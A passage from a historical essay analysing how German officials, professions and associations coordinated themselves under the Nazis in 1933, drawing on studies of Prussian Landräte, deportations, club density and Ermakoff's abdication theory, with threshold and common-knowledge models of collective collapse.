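Hitler had a much larger force of his own than either Kapp or Yoon. The SA had between 400,000 and 500,000 men in January 1933, several times as many as the army. By early 1934 it had about three million, partly because Hitler had placed much of the Stahlhelm under its command.

Göring's order of 22 February 1933 turned some of these men into policemen. Of the 50,000 auxiliaries in Prussia, about 25,000 came from the SA, 15,000 from the SS and 10,000 from the Stahlhelm. They wore their own uniforms with a white armband and carried police weapons. The order enlarged Prussia's police by more than half within weeks, without having to train recruits or test their loyalty. Before the order, a regular constable who saw stormtroopers beating up a Communist could have arrested them, but now the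 attackers might be police officers themselves.

The auxiliaries could raid a party office or guard a camp, but few could run a tax office. The Nazi Party had about 850,000 members in January 1933, too few to replace the country's 1.5 million officials even if every member had been qualified.

By 1 May 1933, when the Nazi Party stopped admitting most new applicants, it had about 2.5 million members, roughly two-thirds of whom had joined in the previous three months. Longstanding members mocked the newcomers as "March violets" and doubted their convictions, often with good reason. But even insincere converts were useful, because they already knew how to do their jobs and, having joined out of fear or ambition, were unlikely to risk their posts by refusing orders.

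The Nazis reduced the number of loyal people they needed by putting a commissioner in charge of an institution and keeping its staff. They had done this in the states in March with the Reich commissioners, and Ley did the same in the unions, instructing his men in a circular to urge most union employees to carry on working. A commissioner did not have to understand the work in detail. He controlled appointments and payments, and could call in the SA if anyone refused. One reliable man could therefore take over an office of several hundred people, provided they kept working, which officials had refused to do for Kapp.

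### Officials who already disliked the republic

Many officials needed little persuasion because the republic had inherited them from the Kaiser. Bondeli studied the Landräte, who headed the administration and police in the more than 400 rural counties of Prussia. They decided whether a party could march and where to send police when a fight broke out. Bondeli classed a Landrat as "traditional elite" if he had held his post since before the 1918 revolution or was a noble, and as an "outsider" otherwise.

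The study compares counties where an outsider replaced a traditional Landrat with counties where a traditional one stayed in office, before and after each change, through the 1920s and up to 1932. After a replacement, fewer Nazi candidates from the county ran for office, and the Nazi vote was about two percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been. The parties that supported the republic gained more than three points. The yearly risk of a political killing in the county fell by three to four percentage points. Replacement had no clear effect on the Communists, probably because traditional officials had never been lenient with them.

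These estimates are less certain than they look. The effect on the Nazi vote only just passes a lenient test of statistical significance. Political killings occurred in about 3 per cent of county-years, so the estimated fall is larger than the average risk. The preferred method also leaves out nearly half the counties, because they already had an outsider when the data began. Bondeli's best argument for a causal effect is that most of the officials who were replaced had retired or fallen ill, at an average age of 57, rather than been removed because of local politics.

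One such official, Hermann Rotberg, Landrat of Fallingbostel, repeatedly asked for medical leave to avoid speaking on the republic's constitution day. The Prussian government removed him in 1930 for opposing its limits on Hitler Youth recruitment in schools. He returned to office right after Papen took over Prussia in 1932 and later served under the Nazis. Another, Herbert von Bismarck in Regenwalde, kept using stationery with the emblems of the empire. He lost his post in 1931 after campaigning to bring down the Prussian government, and in early 1933 he was briefly Göring's state secretary in the Prussian interior ministry.

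The republic had also been short of loyal staff. Senior posts normally required a law degree and a pass in difficult state examinations, and few working-class or Jewish candidates had been able to gain these qualifications. Prussia opened the office of Landrat to people without them, but it had to keep paying the officials it removed much of their salary. The republic therefore replaced hostile officials slowly, and in 1933 Hitler could use those who remained.

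Bondeli's data end before Hitler took office, so they can't show how traditional officials behaved during the takeover. Officials who disliked the republic did not always support the Nazis. But an official like Rotberg, who would not celebrate the constitution, was unlikely to risk his career to defend it.

### Whether a capable administration resists or serves

One view, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, is that professional officials will delay or refuse illegal orders when a government turns to repression. The opposing view is that an efficient administration will serve any government, so building one carries a risk. In *The Cost of State-Building*, Heldring (2025) tests these views by comparing places on either side of Prussia's old border.

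Prussia had reformed its local government earlier and more thoroughly than most German states. Heldring counted the Jews deported between 1941 and 1945 from each of the 525 municipalities within 50 kilometres of Prussia's 1871 border, adjusting for the Jewish population in 1939. The Gestapo ran the deportations, but town officials helped by updating address lists and arranging transport to the station. Heldring also traced 425 train transports, which made it possible to compare stops made by the same train.

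| Comparison | Result on the Prussian side |
|---|---|
| Deportees per municipality near the border | About 37% more |
| Deportees per local official near the border | About 16% more |
| Deportees when a transport came, all Germany | About 30% more |
| Deportees per stop of the same train, all Germany | About 74% more |
| Antisemitic incidents near the border, 1930–33 | No difference |

For a typical border municipality, the difference in the first row amounts to 126 deportees instead of 88. The 74 per cent figure is so high partly because it includes Berlin. Before 1933, party thugs rather than town officials carried out most antisemitic attacks, and these attacks did not differ across the border. This suggests that the later gap in deportations came from the administration rather than from stronger antisemitism among Prussians.

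The study gives good evidence that administrative skill made persecution more effective. It offers less evidence about whether officials would have resisted in 1933, because by 1941 the regime had purged the service, frightened those who stayed, and given its orders legal form. Heldring leaves open whether officials would have acted the same way without legal cover. Some refused even under these conditions. Friedrich Lehmann, who ran Frankfurt's finance department, had Jews taken off transport lists and in 1944 hid a Jewish woman in his home.

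Skill alone was also not enough. The difference appeared mainly in places where the Nazi vote had been high, where district officials had been eager to deport people before Berlin ordered it, and where the local administration was more hierarchical.

Heldring's figures on ordinary services are more relevant to the takeover. Prussian towns collected more tax per head than towns across the border before 1933, and their lead was almost the same afterwards. If their officials had deliberately worked more slowly under the Nazis, that lead should have shrunk, unless officials across the border had slowed down just as much.

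### Where the shortage still showed

The Nazis had plenty of men for raids but too few who could run government offices. Some of their appointments were unsuitable. Edmund Heines, an SA leader convicted over a political killing, became police president of Breslau in March 1933. In Bavaria, Röhm's SA commissioners gave orders to district officials who also answered to the state's new Nazi ministers. The auxiliary police had become a source of disorder, and Göring dissolved the Prussian force in August.

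The economy worried Hitler most. On 6 July he told the Reich governors not to dismiss a good businessman for not yet being a National Socialist, especially if the Nazi replacing him knew nothing about business. A week earlier he had chosen Kurt Schmitt, the head of the Allianz insurance company, to succeed Hugenberg as economics minister. Schmitt had joined the party only that spring, and Hitler chose him over Otto Wagener, the party's own economic expert, whose friends had lobbied for his appointment.

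This dependence gave experienced people some bargaining power, and a few used it, as officials in the finance ministry did during the civil service purge. But they mostly protected colleagues and budgets and hardly ever tried to stop the arrests.

Even the political police relied on men from the old service. Rudolf Diels, the first head of the Gestapo, had worked in the Prussian interior ministry under the Social Democrat Severing. In Munich the SS kept on Heinrich Müller, a detective who had specialised in Communists, although local Nazis remembered that he had acted against their party too. Müller joined the Nazi Party only in 1939, the year he took charge of the Gestapo.

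## Professions and associations that coordinated themselves

The Nazis' shortage of capable staff mattered less in professional bodies, faculties and clubs, because members themselves often changed the rules, leaders and membership lists. Some acted before anyone ordered them to, while others gave in to demands or violence.

### Judges and lawyers

On 11 March 1933 stormtroopers broke into the court building in Breslau and drove out Jewish judges and lawyers. The court suspended its sittings for three days. When it reopened, it let in only 17 of the city's 364 Jewish lawyers.

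The German Judges' Federation, the profession's national association, did not take up the protest. On 19 March its leaders declared their full confidence in the new government, although no law or order required them to. On 7 April its chairman, Karl Linz, visited Hitler, who assured him that judges would remain independent, apart from certain necessary measures. The civil service law of the same day also covered judges. In early October about 10,000 jurists raised their right arms outside the supreme court in Leipzig and swore to follow Hitler's course to the end of their days. By the end of the year the League of National Socialist German Jurists, led by Hitler's former defence lawyer Hans Frank, had absorbed the federation.

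On 26 March the board of the German Lawyers' Association welcomed the strengthening of national feeling. Most lawyers were self-employed, so the civil service law did not cover them, but a separate law of 7 April let the authorities withdraw the licences of Jewish lawyers (Rossol and Ziemann). In Prussia more than a quarter of lawyers were Jewish or of Jewish descent. Over half of this group could keep practising at first, because the law had much the same exemptions as the civil service law. Lawyers had complained for years that there were too many of them, and each withdrawn licence left clients for those who remained. The association did not defend the members it was losing. Its Jewish board members gave up their seats that spring, and it also became part of Frank's league.

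### Doctors

Alfons Stauder chaired both of the main national doctors' organisations, one of which, the Hartmannbund, bargained with the health insurance funds over fees. In late March the organisations sent Hitler a message of welcome, and on 24 March Stauder placed them under Gerhard Wagner, the head of the Nazi doctors' league. Their leaders then asked regional branches to remove Jewish colleagues from boards and committees.

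The state followed a month later with an ordinance of 22 April that barred "non-Aryan" and Communist doctors from treating patients insured with the public funds, with exemptions similar to those for lawyers. Most doctors earned most of their income from these patients. About 8,000 of Germany's roughly 52,000 doctors were Jewish or of Jewish descent. Since the early 1930s the rules had allowed only one insurance doctor for every 600 insured people, so many young doctors were waiting for a place, and the ordinance created vacancies for them. The historian Michael Kater estimates that about 45 per cent of doctors eventually joined the Nazi Party, a higher share than in most other professions.

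Doctors gave up control of their organisations, but those who remained gained patients. Their leaders made the offer to Wagner before the ordinance, so they can't have been responding to it. But they knew what his league wanted, because it had campaigned against Jewish doctors for years.

### Universities

Two days before the election of 5 March, 301 university teachers published an appeal for Hitler. They were a small minority, and in many places students pushed harder than professors. A lecture published by the Dokumentations- und Kulturzentrum Deutscher Sinti und Roma describes how a nationalist and antisemitic student movement gained great influence at Heidelberg, probably the most liberal university in the republic. The professors resisted so little that the lecturer speaks of the university's self-coordination. *Unterwerfung mit Schriftenverbrennung* (Kailer and Schwöbel, 2007) describes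 Giessen, where the university paid homage on 8 May to the governments of the Reich and of Hesse. Students marched through the town with torches, and the event included a book burning.

Some professors went further than the government had asked. James Franck, a Nobel laureate in physics at Göttingen, was exempt from the civil service law because he had fought in the war. He resigned anyway on 17 April, in public protest at the treatment of other Jews. A week later 42 of Göttingen's professors and lecturers issued a statement condemning his resignation as an aid to foreign propaganda and urging the government to speed up the purge. Under Nazi rule almost one in five university teachers lost their posts, most of them on racial grounds. Younger academics took many of the vacant chairs.

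The historian Dieter Langewiesche, in a study of Tübingen used by Rossol and Ziemann, distinguishes two kinds of adaptation among professors. Adaptation was "illusory" when professors misread the Nazis, as was common in the humanities and social sciences, and "identifying" when they offered the regime their own programmes, as some scientists did. A smaller group tried to preserve the university by keeping their distance from politics.

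The philosopher Martin Heidegger seems to fit the "illusory" type. His colleagues at Freiburg elected him rector on 21 April. He hoped to give the movement intellectual leadership, but resigned a year later, when it was clear that the party did not want it from him. Professors who kept their distance from politics protected some teaching and research, but they also took no part in disputes over their colleagues' dismissal.

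### The women's federation

The Federation of German Women's Associations was the umbrella organisation of the middle-class women's movement. In May 1933 Lydia Gottschewski, the leader of a new Nazi women's front, demanded that it expel its Jewish members, give Nazis leading posts and accept Hitler's leadership. The board, under Agnes von Zahn-Harnack, dissolved the federation on 15 May rather than carry out the expulsions. Its member associations then had to deal with Gottschewski one by one, and many accepted her terms.

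Some of the movement's best-known figures did not oppose the new state. Gertrud Bäumer had led the federation from 1910 to 1919 and had publicly criticised the Nazis before 1933, but she now wrote that it was "completely indifferent" whether women had to find their place in a parliamentary, a democratic or a fascist state. She lost her post in the Reich interior ministry that year but could keep publishing her magazine. Else Frobenius, a journalist from the movement's conservative wing, joined the Nazi Party on 1 May and celebrated the Third Reich in a book that summer.

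### The gymnasts

The German Gymnastics Federation had little enthusiasm for the republic, but it adopted a democratic constitution in 1919. Peiffer (2007), in *unser Verein ist judenfrei*, shows that its leaders quickly abandoned this constitution in the spring of 1933, when the main committee adopted the "leader principle", under which superiors appoint their subordinates. The outgoing president, Alexander Dominicus, a liberal and former Prussian interior minister, wrote that he would not object, since elected bodies had made decisions slow.

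The gymnastics federation's new leader, Edmund Neuendorff, abolished elections above the level of the local club, although only the federation's national assembly could legally change its rules. He would appoint the board himself, and the district heads after consulting the districts. Clubs could still elect a chairman, but someone higher up had to confirm him. The leader of the Hanover and Brunswick district told Social Democrats and Communists to resign their offices at once. By mid-May Neuendorff had installed new heads in 11 of the 19 districts. The federation also expelled its Jewish members and told its clubs not to admit entire clubs from the socialist workers' sports movement. On 16 May Neuendorff proposed to Hitler that the gymnasts march into the Third Reich shoulder to shoulder with the SA.

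Peiffer describes this as a race between clubs and associations, which the government's own sports leadership eventually tried to slow. Germany was to host the 1936 Olympic Games, and the expulsion of Jewish athletes was damaging its reputation. A paper from the Bundestag's research service is more cautious about coordination in general and says that institutions usually adapted under compulsion. Peiffer's dates are more persuasive for the gymnasts, since Neuendorff promised more than anyone had demanded. The gymnasts' federation still ceased to exist in 1936.

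### Northeim

William Sheridan Allen's *The Nazi Seizure of Power* (1965) studies the Nazi takeover of one small town, Northeim in the Prussian province of Hanover, which Allen first called "Thalburg" to protect the people he had interviewed. He drew on those interviews and on the town's newspapers, budgets and court records, and concluded that the seizure of power came largely from below.

The Nazis had nearly two thirds of the vote in Northeim by 1932. *All Politics is Local* (Bergerson, 2008) reports that they ran their party like careful small businessmen. They had to pay for their own speakers, so they chose topics that drew an audience. Middle-class residents disliked the party's violence but feared the Social Democrats more, and respected local people made the party acceptable in their circles. In the spring of 1933 the local leader, who owned a hardware shop, took over the town administration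 with only general directives from above. The police searched for weapons that Marxists were supposed to have hidden. Neighbours denounced each other, and people began to avoid those who had fallen out of favour.

According to a 1965 review of Allen's book about Northeim in The New York Review of Books, the town's mixed choir, retailers' association, rifle clubs and a building society all got Nazi leaders. Other clubs dissolved, but informal circles kept meeting for beer and cards. Allen thought the new system had "atomized" the town, as people stopped meeting and trusting each other. The reviewer doubted this, because everyone in Northeim still knew everyone else. Both may be partly right, since a card circle can survive without being able to organise anything. The retailers' association could no longer object to a boycott once it had a Nazi chairman.

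The reviewer also found little serious violence in the town. If so, local terror alone can't explain how readily people adapted, although they could read in their newspapers about arrests and camps elsewhere. Many told Allen that they had not understood what Nazism would bring. Bergerson thinks Allen trusted them too much, because the local Nazis had advertised their aims for years and people adjusted their behaviour too accurately to have been ignorant of those aims.

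Northeim was one of the few towns that gave the Nazis an absolute majority before 1933. Bergerson accepts that it was not typical, but thinks that local activists, neighbours and national policy interacted in the same way everywhere. This is plausible for small Protestant towns but less so for Catholic villages or the working-class districts of Berlin, where the Nazis had fewer friends among local club chairmen.

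### Club life and entry into the Nazi Party

Clubs had already helped the Nazi Party to grow. Alexis de Tocqueville, writing about the United States in 1835, argued that voluntary associations sustain democracy, and the American political scientist Robert Putnam later revived the idea. After 1945, theorists of "mass society" attributed Nazism to people's loss of social ties. *Bowling for Fascism* (Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth, 2017) tested both claims with data from 229 German towns and cities.

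"Bowling for Fascism" counts 22,127 associations listed in city directories from the 1920s, leaving out political and religious ones. Nearly half were sports clubs, choirs and animal breeders' clubs. The paper compares the number of associations per 1,000 inhabitants in each town with a sample of Nazi Party membership cards. In that sample, 9,169 cards belonged to people in these towns who had joined between 1925 and January 1933. The comparison adjusts for town size and for the shares of Catholics and industrial workers.

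Towns with more clubs than the median had about 35 Nazi Party entrants per 1,000 inhabitants, 27 per cent more than the 28 in other towns. The pattern held for both chess clubs, which admitted anyone, and exclusive gentlemen's clubs. The link was strongest before 1929, when the party was small and most people had not yet met a member. Emil Wissner, for example, a salesman in Marburg who had belonged to gymnastics clubs since 1904, joined the party in 1929 and used his position in the clubs to recruit for it.

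To test whether towns with many clubs had been more nationalist to begin with, Satyanath and colleagues used the number of gymnasts and singers each town had in the early 1860s, when gymnastics and singing clubs were mostly liberal. Towns with more gymnasts and singers then also had more clubs in the 1920s. Measured this way, the link between clubs and Nazi Party entry was, if anything, larger, but it was no longer statistically significant when they compared only towns within the same state.

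The effect also depended on state politics. Satyanath and colleagues ranked the states by how long the same government and the same party had stayed in office, and how long a party loyal to the republic had governed. The table shows the difference in party entry, in standard deviations, between towns one standard deviation apart in club density.

| Towns | Number | Difference in party entry |
|---|---|---|
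| Less stable states outside Prussia | 58 | 0.44 |
| More stable states outside Prussia | 48 | −0.02 |
| Prussia | 119 | 0.14, not clearly different from zero |

The gap between the first two rows is unlikely to be due to chance, but its cause is less certain. Prussia's government was stable, but it also banned Nazi marches and uniforms and kept Hitler from speaking for long periods. The ranking also partly measures whether republicans were in power. Such governments may have weakened the Nazis directly, and stability may have mattered less.

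The study ends in January 1933, so it measures Nazi recruitment, not what clubs did after Hitler took office. It is still strong evidence against the belief that associations protect democracy merely by existing. Clubs gave their members trust and regular contact, which Nazis could use as easily as democrats. The average link between clubs and recruitment was weak in Prussia, yet Nazis in the Prussian town of Northeim made good use of local networks.

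### Officials who adapted in 1918 and again in 1933

Many historians attribute self-coordination to conviction, or at least to partial agreement with Nazi aims. In *‘Self-Coordination’ and Its Origins*, O'Byrne (2022) questions this explanation for senior civil servants, arguing that they had behaved in much the same way fifteen years earlier toward a democracy that most of them disliked.

Franz Schlegelberger, the state secretary in the Reich justice ministry, at first resisted Hitler. In early March 1933 Hitler wanted to execute Marinus van der Lubbe for the Reichstag fire, although arson had not carried the death penalty at the time of the fire. Schlegelberger told the cabinet that no civilised country punished people under a law made after the act. By the end of the month he had presented a draft law that applied the death penalty retroactively, and van der Lubbe was beheaded the following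 January. Schlegelberger also presented the decree setting up special courts, which tried political cases by a shortened procedure.

In February, Johannes Krohn of the labour ministry rejected an order from Hitler about charges for medicine. In March he drafted a law to remove hostile members from works councils, the elected bodies that represented employees. Nazi gangs were already driving these people out of the factories, and the final version of the law let the labour minister regulate the purge. Krohn thus gave the Nazis what they wanted while preserving his ministry's authority.

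In October 1918 Theodor Lewald, a senior official in the Kaiser's interior office, had been in a similar position. He first tried to change the imperial constitution as little as possible. When the parties in parliament demanded more, he and his staff spent a single day drafting amendments that made the chancellor answerable to parliament and put the army under civilian control. After the Kaiser fell, Lewald helped write the republic's constitution. Other officials stayed because they feared civil war or the collapse of the administration.

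O'Byrne concludes that ministries adapt to survive and can rely on salary, status and routine to make officials do the work whatever they believe. After the war, Krohn said that January 1933 had looked to him like the many changes of government he had already served under. This was a convenient defence, but it is consistent with his career.

The comparison shows that officials did not need to be Nazis to serve Hitler, but not that their beliefs were irrelevant. O'Byrne studies only a few senior officials, and both Schlegelberger and Krohn held conservative, anti-republican views. Lewald had to give up a form of government he valued in 1918, while Schlegelberger had to give up a legal principle in 1933. The second concession was far more serious for the people affected, and an official with stronger liberal convictions might have resigned over it.

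### Weighing the explanations

Fear is a good explanation for silence, since after the attacks on the courts a lawyer who spoke up for Jewish colleagues could expect a visit from the SA. But fear gives people a reason to do only what is demanded, so it doesn't explain the Göttingen statement or Neuendorff's offer to Hitler. Conviction explains these better, as the gymnasts' leaders had held nationalist views for years. Conviction was often only partial, however. Theodor Heuss, a liberal deputy who later became West Germany's first president, rejected the antisemitic measures but wrote in May that he was ready to see the positive side of other measures.

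The evidence for career advantage is strongest in medicine and law, where those who remained gained patients and clients. Peiffer leaves open whether sports officials also acted from ambition, because historians have studied too few of their biographies. Material gain does not prove motive, since members profited from expulsions whether or not they had wanted them.

Ministries that cooperated in the hope of surviving did survive, but most associations did not. The judges' and lawyers' associations disappeared within a year and the gymnasts' federation within about three. Hitler needed a justice ministry to draft his laws, but the party had its own leagues for jurists and doctors and could absorb the older associations once their members had joined. Cooperation was all the association leaders had to bargain with, and those who offered it early lost that leverage.

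### Those who refused

Refusals in the professions were rare, and most came from individuals. Eduard Spranger, a conservative professor of education in Berlin, had sympathised with the national revival. On 25 April he offered his resignation over the students' campaign against "un-German" books and professors and over a new chair the ministry had created without consulting the faculty. No other professor resigned with him, and in June he withdrew his resignation and kept his post. Tenorth (1990), in *Eduard Sprangers hochschulpolitischer Konflikt 1933*, treats the affair as a case of political action by a Prussian scholar.

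In June 1933 the Prussian education ministry wanted Otto Krayer, a pharmacologist who was not Jewish, to take over a chair in Düsseldorf from which it had removed a Jewish colleague. Krayer wrote back that he considered the exclusion of Jewish scientists an injustice and could not profit from it. The ministry barred him from Prussia's universities and state libraries. He left Germany and later became a professor at Harvard.

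Franck emigrated too, and none of the three went to prison for his protest. Academics with an international reputation could find work abroad, while a country doctor or a judge trained only in German law had little hope of doing so. But the 42 signatories in Göttingen would have faced no penalty for keeping quiet about Franck, and most of their colleagues did not sign.

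## Models of why institutions give way together

Between 5 March and 22 June 1933, the last independent state governments, the judges' federation, the main doctors' organisations, the free trade unions, the women's federation and the Social Democratic Party all submitted, dissolved or fell to force. They had different members, resources and enemies, yet they all failed within four months. Each may have been weak for its own reasons, with the timing a coincidence. The failures may instead have had a common cause, such as the Reichstag Fire Decree. Or they may have spread by contagion, with each surrender making the next more likely.

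### Why coincidence is unlikely

If each of the six would collapse about once in ten years on its own, its chance of collapsing in any given half-year is about 1 in 20. If the six are independent, the chance that all of them collapse in a given half-year is (1/20)⁶, or 1 in 64 million.

The table compares this with other assumptions. In the common-cause row, a crisis comes in one half-year out of 20 and gives each institution a 90 per cent chance of failing. In the contagion row, each institution has only its own 5 per cent risk at first, but each failure then has a 90 per cent chance of bringing down the next.

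| Assumption | Chance that all six fail in a given half-year |
|---|---|
| Independent, 5% risk each | 1 in 64 million |
| Independent, 50% risk each | 1 in 64 |
| Common cause | About 1 in 38 |
| Contagion | About 1 in 6 |

People study Germany because its institutions collapsed, so a fair test must also count the places and periods in which nothing happened. Even across 200 countries over a century, or 40,000 half-years, the odds of finding one such coincidence would be about 1 in 1,600. A 50 per cent risk would make coincidence more plausible, but institutions that fragile would hardly have lasted through the 1920s.

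The calculation can't distinguish a common cause from contagion, because the last two rows depend entirely on the assumed probabilities. It also doesn't rule out weakness as a factor. Mass unemployment had crippled the unions, for example, but it had done so for years and so doesn't explain why they fell specifically in May 1933.

### Granovetter's threshold model

The best-known model of contagion is in the sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). It covers choices between two options, such as joining a riot or staying out, where how much a person stands to lose from each option depends on how many others have chosen it. For instance, the police are less likely to catch any one rioter in a large crowd. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before he does. At that point, he begins to gain more than he loses by acting.

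Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the window still breaks but nobody follows. The two crowds are almost identical, yet a newspaper would describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker. Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer individuals' preferences from what the group did.

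Let F(x) be the share of the group with a threshold of x or lower, and r(t) the share that has acted by step t. Then r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], and the process stops when F(r) = r. The result depends on the whole distribution of thresholds, not just the average. If the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 12, the riot stops at about four people, but if the standard deviation is 13, nearly everyone joins.

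For institutions under pressure from a government, "acting" means giving way, so an institution's threshold is the number of others that must give way before it does. In an invented example with ten institutions, A has a threshold of 0, B and C have 1, D has 2, E and F have 4, G has 6, H has 7, and I and J have 8. A gives way without waiting for anyone, perhaps because it agrees with the government. B and C follow. That makes three, more than D needs, and once D gives way there are four, enough for E and F. G then gives way, followed by H and finally I and J.

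If D's threshold is 4 instead of 2, the cascade stops after A, B and C, because each remaining institution gives way only after at least four others have.

| Step | Total given way if D's threshold is 2 | Total given way if D's threshold is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 7 | 3 |
| 6 | 8 | 3 |
| 7 | 10 | 3 |

Raising E's threshold from 4 to 5 only delays the collapse, and raising H's from 7 to 9 saves only H, I and J. If A's threshold were 1, none of the ten would ever give way, even though A, B and C would each yield as soon as one other institution did.

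Common causes and contagion can also combine. Suppose the cascade has stopped at three because D held out, and a wave of arrests then lowers every threshold by one. D, E and F now need only three others, so they give way, and the remaining four soon follow. A fairly small shock can therefore finish a stalled collapse.

Granovetter took thresholds as given. Two people can share a threshold for different reasons. He also thought "contagion" a poor word for his model, because people respond to the total number who have acted rather than imitating the last person to act.

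The simplest cascade model counts everyone equally, which is unrealistic. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, describes network models built on the idea that people pay more attention to those they know than to strangers in a distant city. In 1933, for example, the board of the lawyers' association probably cared more about what the judges did than about what the gymnasts did. Slee also complains that important things got lost between Granovetter's work and the later talk of "Twitter revolutions".

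### Concealed preferences and common knowledge

A threshold model assumes that people can see what others do but not what they think. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for publicly expressing views one does not hold. In his account, people weigh the discomfort of lying against the penalty for honesty, which falls as more people speak out. Nobody knows how many others are lying, so a government can look secure until shortly before it falls, as the communist governments of Eastern Europe did in 1989.

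Kuran was mainly explaining revolutions, but the same process can help a government consolidate power. Each critic who falls silent makes the remaining critics look more isolated. In the spring of 1933, a German doctor could read that his association had welcomed Hitler, but he couldn't tell how many of his colleagues objected.

Private contacts do not fully solve this problem. Suppose three professional bodies would each protest, but only if the other two did. A go-between tells each in confidence that the others are willing. Each may still hold back, because it doesn't know whether the others have heard about its willingness. If they haven't, they will stay silent and it will protest alone. The three need common knowledge, which means everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. An open declaration provides this because all three can see that the others have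 heard it.

The political scientist Michael Chwe argued in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that public ceremonies create common knowledge. The Nazis' rallies, and the swastika flags they raised over town halls, created it among supporters and opponents alike. Bans on meetings and newspapers kept the opposition from doing the same, so even if many people still had doubts, they could not count on one another.

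### Ermakoff on the Centre Party's vote

The Centre Party's deputies voted together for the Enabling Act, although several had privately argued against it hours earlier. In *Ruling Oneself Out* (2008), the sociologist Ivan Ermakoff calls their decision an abdication, meaning that a group gives up its own rights or powers. In a later essay, *Abdication and political collapse* (Politika), he examines three common explanations and finds each insufficient.

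Nazis outside the building were threatening trouble if the bill failed. The Social Democrats were in more danger than the Centre, yet all of them who could attend voted no. They still had something to lose, and some had considered abstaining in the hope of an arrangement with the government. Ermakoff concludes that the effect of a threat depends on how people interpret it and on whether they think their colleagues see it the same way.

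The case for miscalculation rests partly on what deputies said later. Oskar Farny of the Centre claimed after the war that nobody in 1933 could have known where Hitler was heading. But in February 1933 Eugen Bolz, a Centre deputy who led Württemberg's government, warned that the Nazis thought the state could do anything. In early March the party's leader, Ludwig Kaas, said the Centre would never tolerate one party's monopoly, and party officials received a confidential memo reminding them of what had happened to the Catholic party in Fascist Italy. Ermakoff thinks that deputies mostly settled on miscalculation as an explanation afterwards, to justify the vote. This goes a little too far, because someone who understood Hitler's aims could still have misjudged how long he would keep his promises to the Centre.

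Centre Party deputies agonised over the Enabling Act, which they would not have done if they had welcomed it. This counts against the view of some historians that the party had drifted towards authoritarian ideas and was not committed to parliamentary democracy. Heinrich Brüning called the bill the most monstrous demand ever made of a parliament, and Friedrich Dessauer wrote that the decision was one of the hardest of his life. Christine Teusch, Helene Weber and the former chancellor Joseph Wirth opposed the bill at the party's meeting on the afternoon of the vote, but no Centre deputy voted no in the chamber.

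Kaas told his colleagues that nobody could take responsibility for an isolated vote and that the vote had to be "depersonalized". Ermakoff builds on this remark to argue that a few deputies had firm views, but most were undecided and did not want to stand out, so each tried to vote as the others would. If the party voted unanimously, no member would have to answer for the result alone.

The Politika essay describes several ways such a group can align. Some members may commit themselves publicly and draw in others one by one, as in Granovetter's model. Members may also sound each other out informally, or guess from a public event how the whole group will react. In the last two cases, they can all move together without anyone visibly going first.

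### The French parliament in July 1940

Ermakoff's other main case is the French parliament's vote on 10 July 1940 to give Marshal Philippe Pétain full powers, including the power to write a new constitution. Germany had defeated France in six weeks, and the parliament met in the spa town of Vichy. The bill passed by 569 votes to 80, with about 20 abstentions. Pierre Laval, Pétain's deputy, had campaigned for it.

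The usual explanations, fear and ideology, don't fully explain the French parliament's vote in July 1940 to give Pétain full powers. There were rumours of a military coup, and German troops were nearby, but 80 members still voted no. Ideology can't explain the size of the majority, since most of the Socialists present voted yes.

Many members of the assembly had reached Vichy only days before and did not know how their colleagues would vote. Every public signal suggested that most would support Pétain. On 9 July the two chambers agreed in principle to revise the constitution, with only four votes against. Édouard Herriot, the respected president of the lower house, told its members that the nation had gathered around Pétain. The next day the assembly closed the debate before the deputy Vincent Badie could read out a motion against full powers. Léon Blum, a former Socialist prime minister,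 later recalled watching men change over two days, as if someone had plunged them into a toxic bath.

The defeat strongly influenced all the members at once, and many would have supported Pétain whatever the others did. Alignment therefore explains the size of the majority better than it explains why there was a majority.

### What sets the direction

Ermakoff's theory explains why the Centre voted as a bloc on 23 March, but it needs something more to explain why the bloc voted yes. A group whose members all want to act alike could just as well refuse together, as the Social Democrats did that day. *Abdication, Collective Alignment, and the Problem of Directionality* (2010), a response to Ermakoff's book, uses the phrase "problem of directionality" for this difficulty.

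Ermakoff's account of the night of 4 August 1789 suggests that when a group is wavering, a prominent member who commits himself in public can decide which way it goes. French noblemen in the National Assembly reacted angrily to attacks on feudal privilege, then hesitated. The duc du Châtelet announced that he was giving up his own feudal rights, and others followed until the assembly had abolished them all.

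In March 1933 the party leaders played this part. Kaas had negotiated with Hitler and favoured voting for the bill, while Otto Wels spoke against it for the Social Democrats. Explaining why the two leaders chose differently requires returning to fear, expectations and ideology. The Centre hoped to protect Catholic schools and officials, and Hitler had made it promises but had offered the Social Democrats nothing comparable. Another response, *Interest, Collusion, and Alignment*, describes the theory as a formal one that can apply to any group facing persecution. The theory is therefore useful well beyond parliaments, but the facts of each case have to explain which way the group goes.

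### How well the models fit the German dates

The occupation of the free unions is a clear case of a common cause. Ley's men entered union offices across Germany at the same hour, so no branch could have given way in response to news that another had.

The state governments fell over several days, between 5 and 10 March, but this timing is only weak evidence of contagion. Frick removed them by telegram whether they gave way or not, and Bavaria's cabinet was still refusing to yield after most of the others had gone. If anything spread from state to state that week, it was the SA's method of attack, which had worked in Hamburg on the first evening.

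The professional bodies fit a threshold model better. The national associations of judges, doctors and lawyers all sided with the government between 19 and 26 March, although no order required it. But all three had seen the same election result and the same attacks on the courts, so they might have reacted at about the same speed without watching each other. To tell whether they did watch each other, a historian would need minutes in which one board discussed what the others had done. The closest evidence is Peiffer's description of gymnastics clubs and federations racing each other.

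Some institutions also fell because others had, without imitating them. The Reichsrat, for example, lost its independence along with the states. As parties disbanded in the summer, those that remained had fewer possible allies, but arrests were also putting pressure on them. Contagion is therefore most convincing as an explanation for organisations that the government had not yet attacked, and least convincing for the unions and the states, which it took by force.

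### American law firms in 2025

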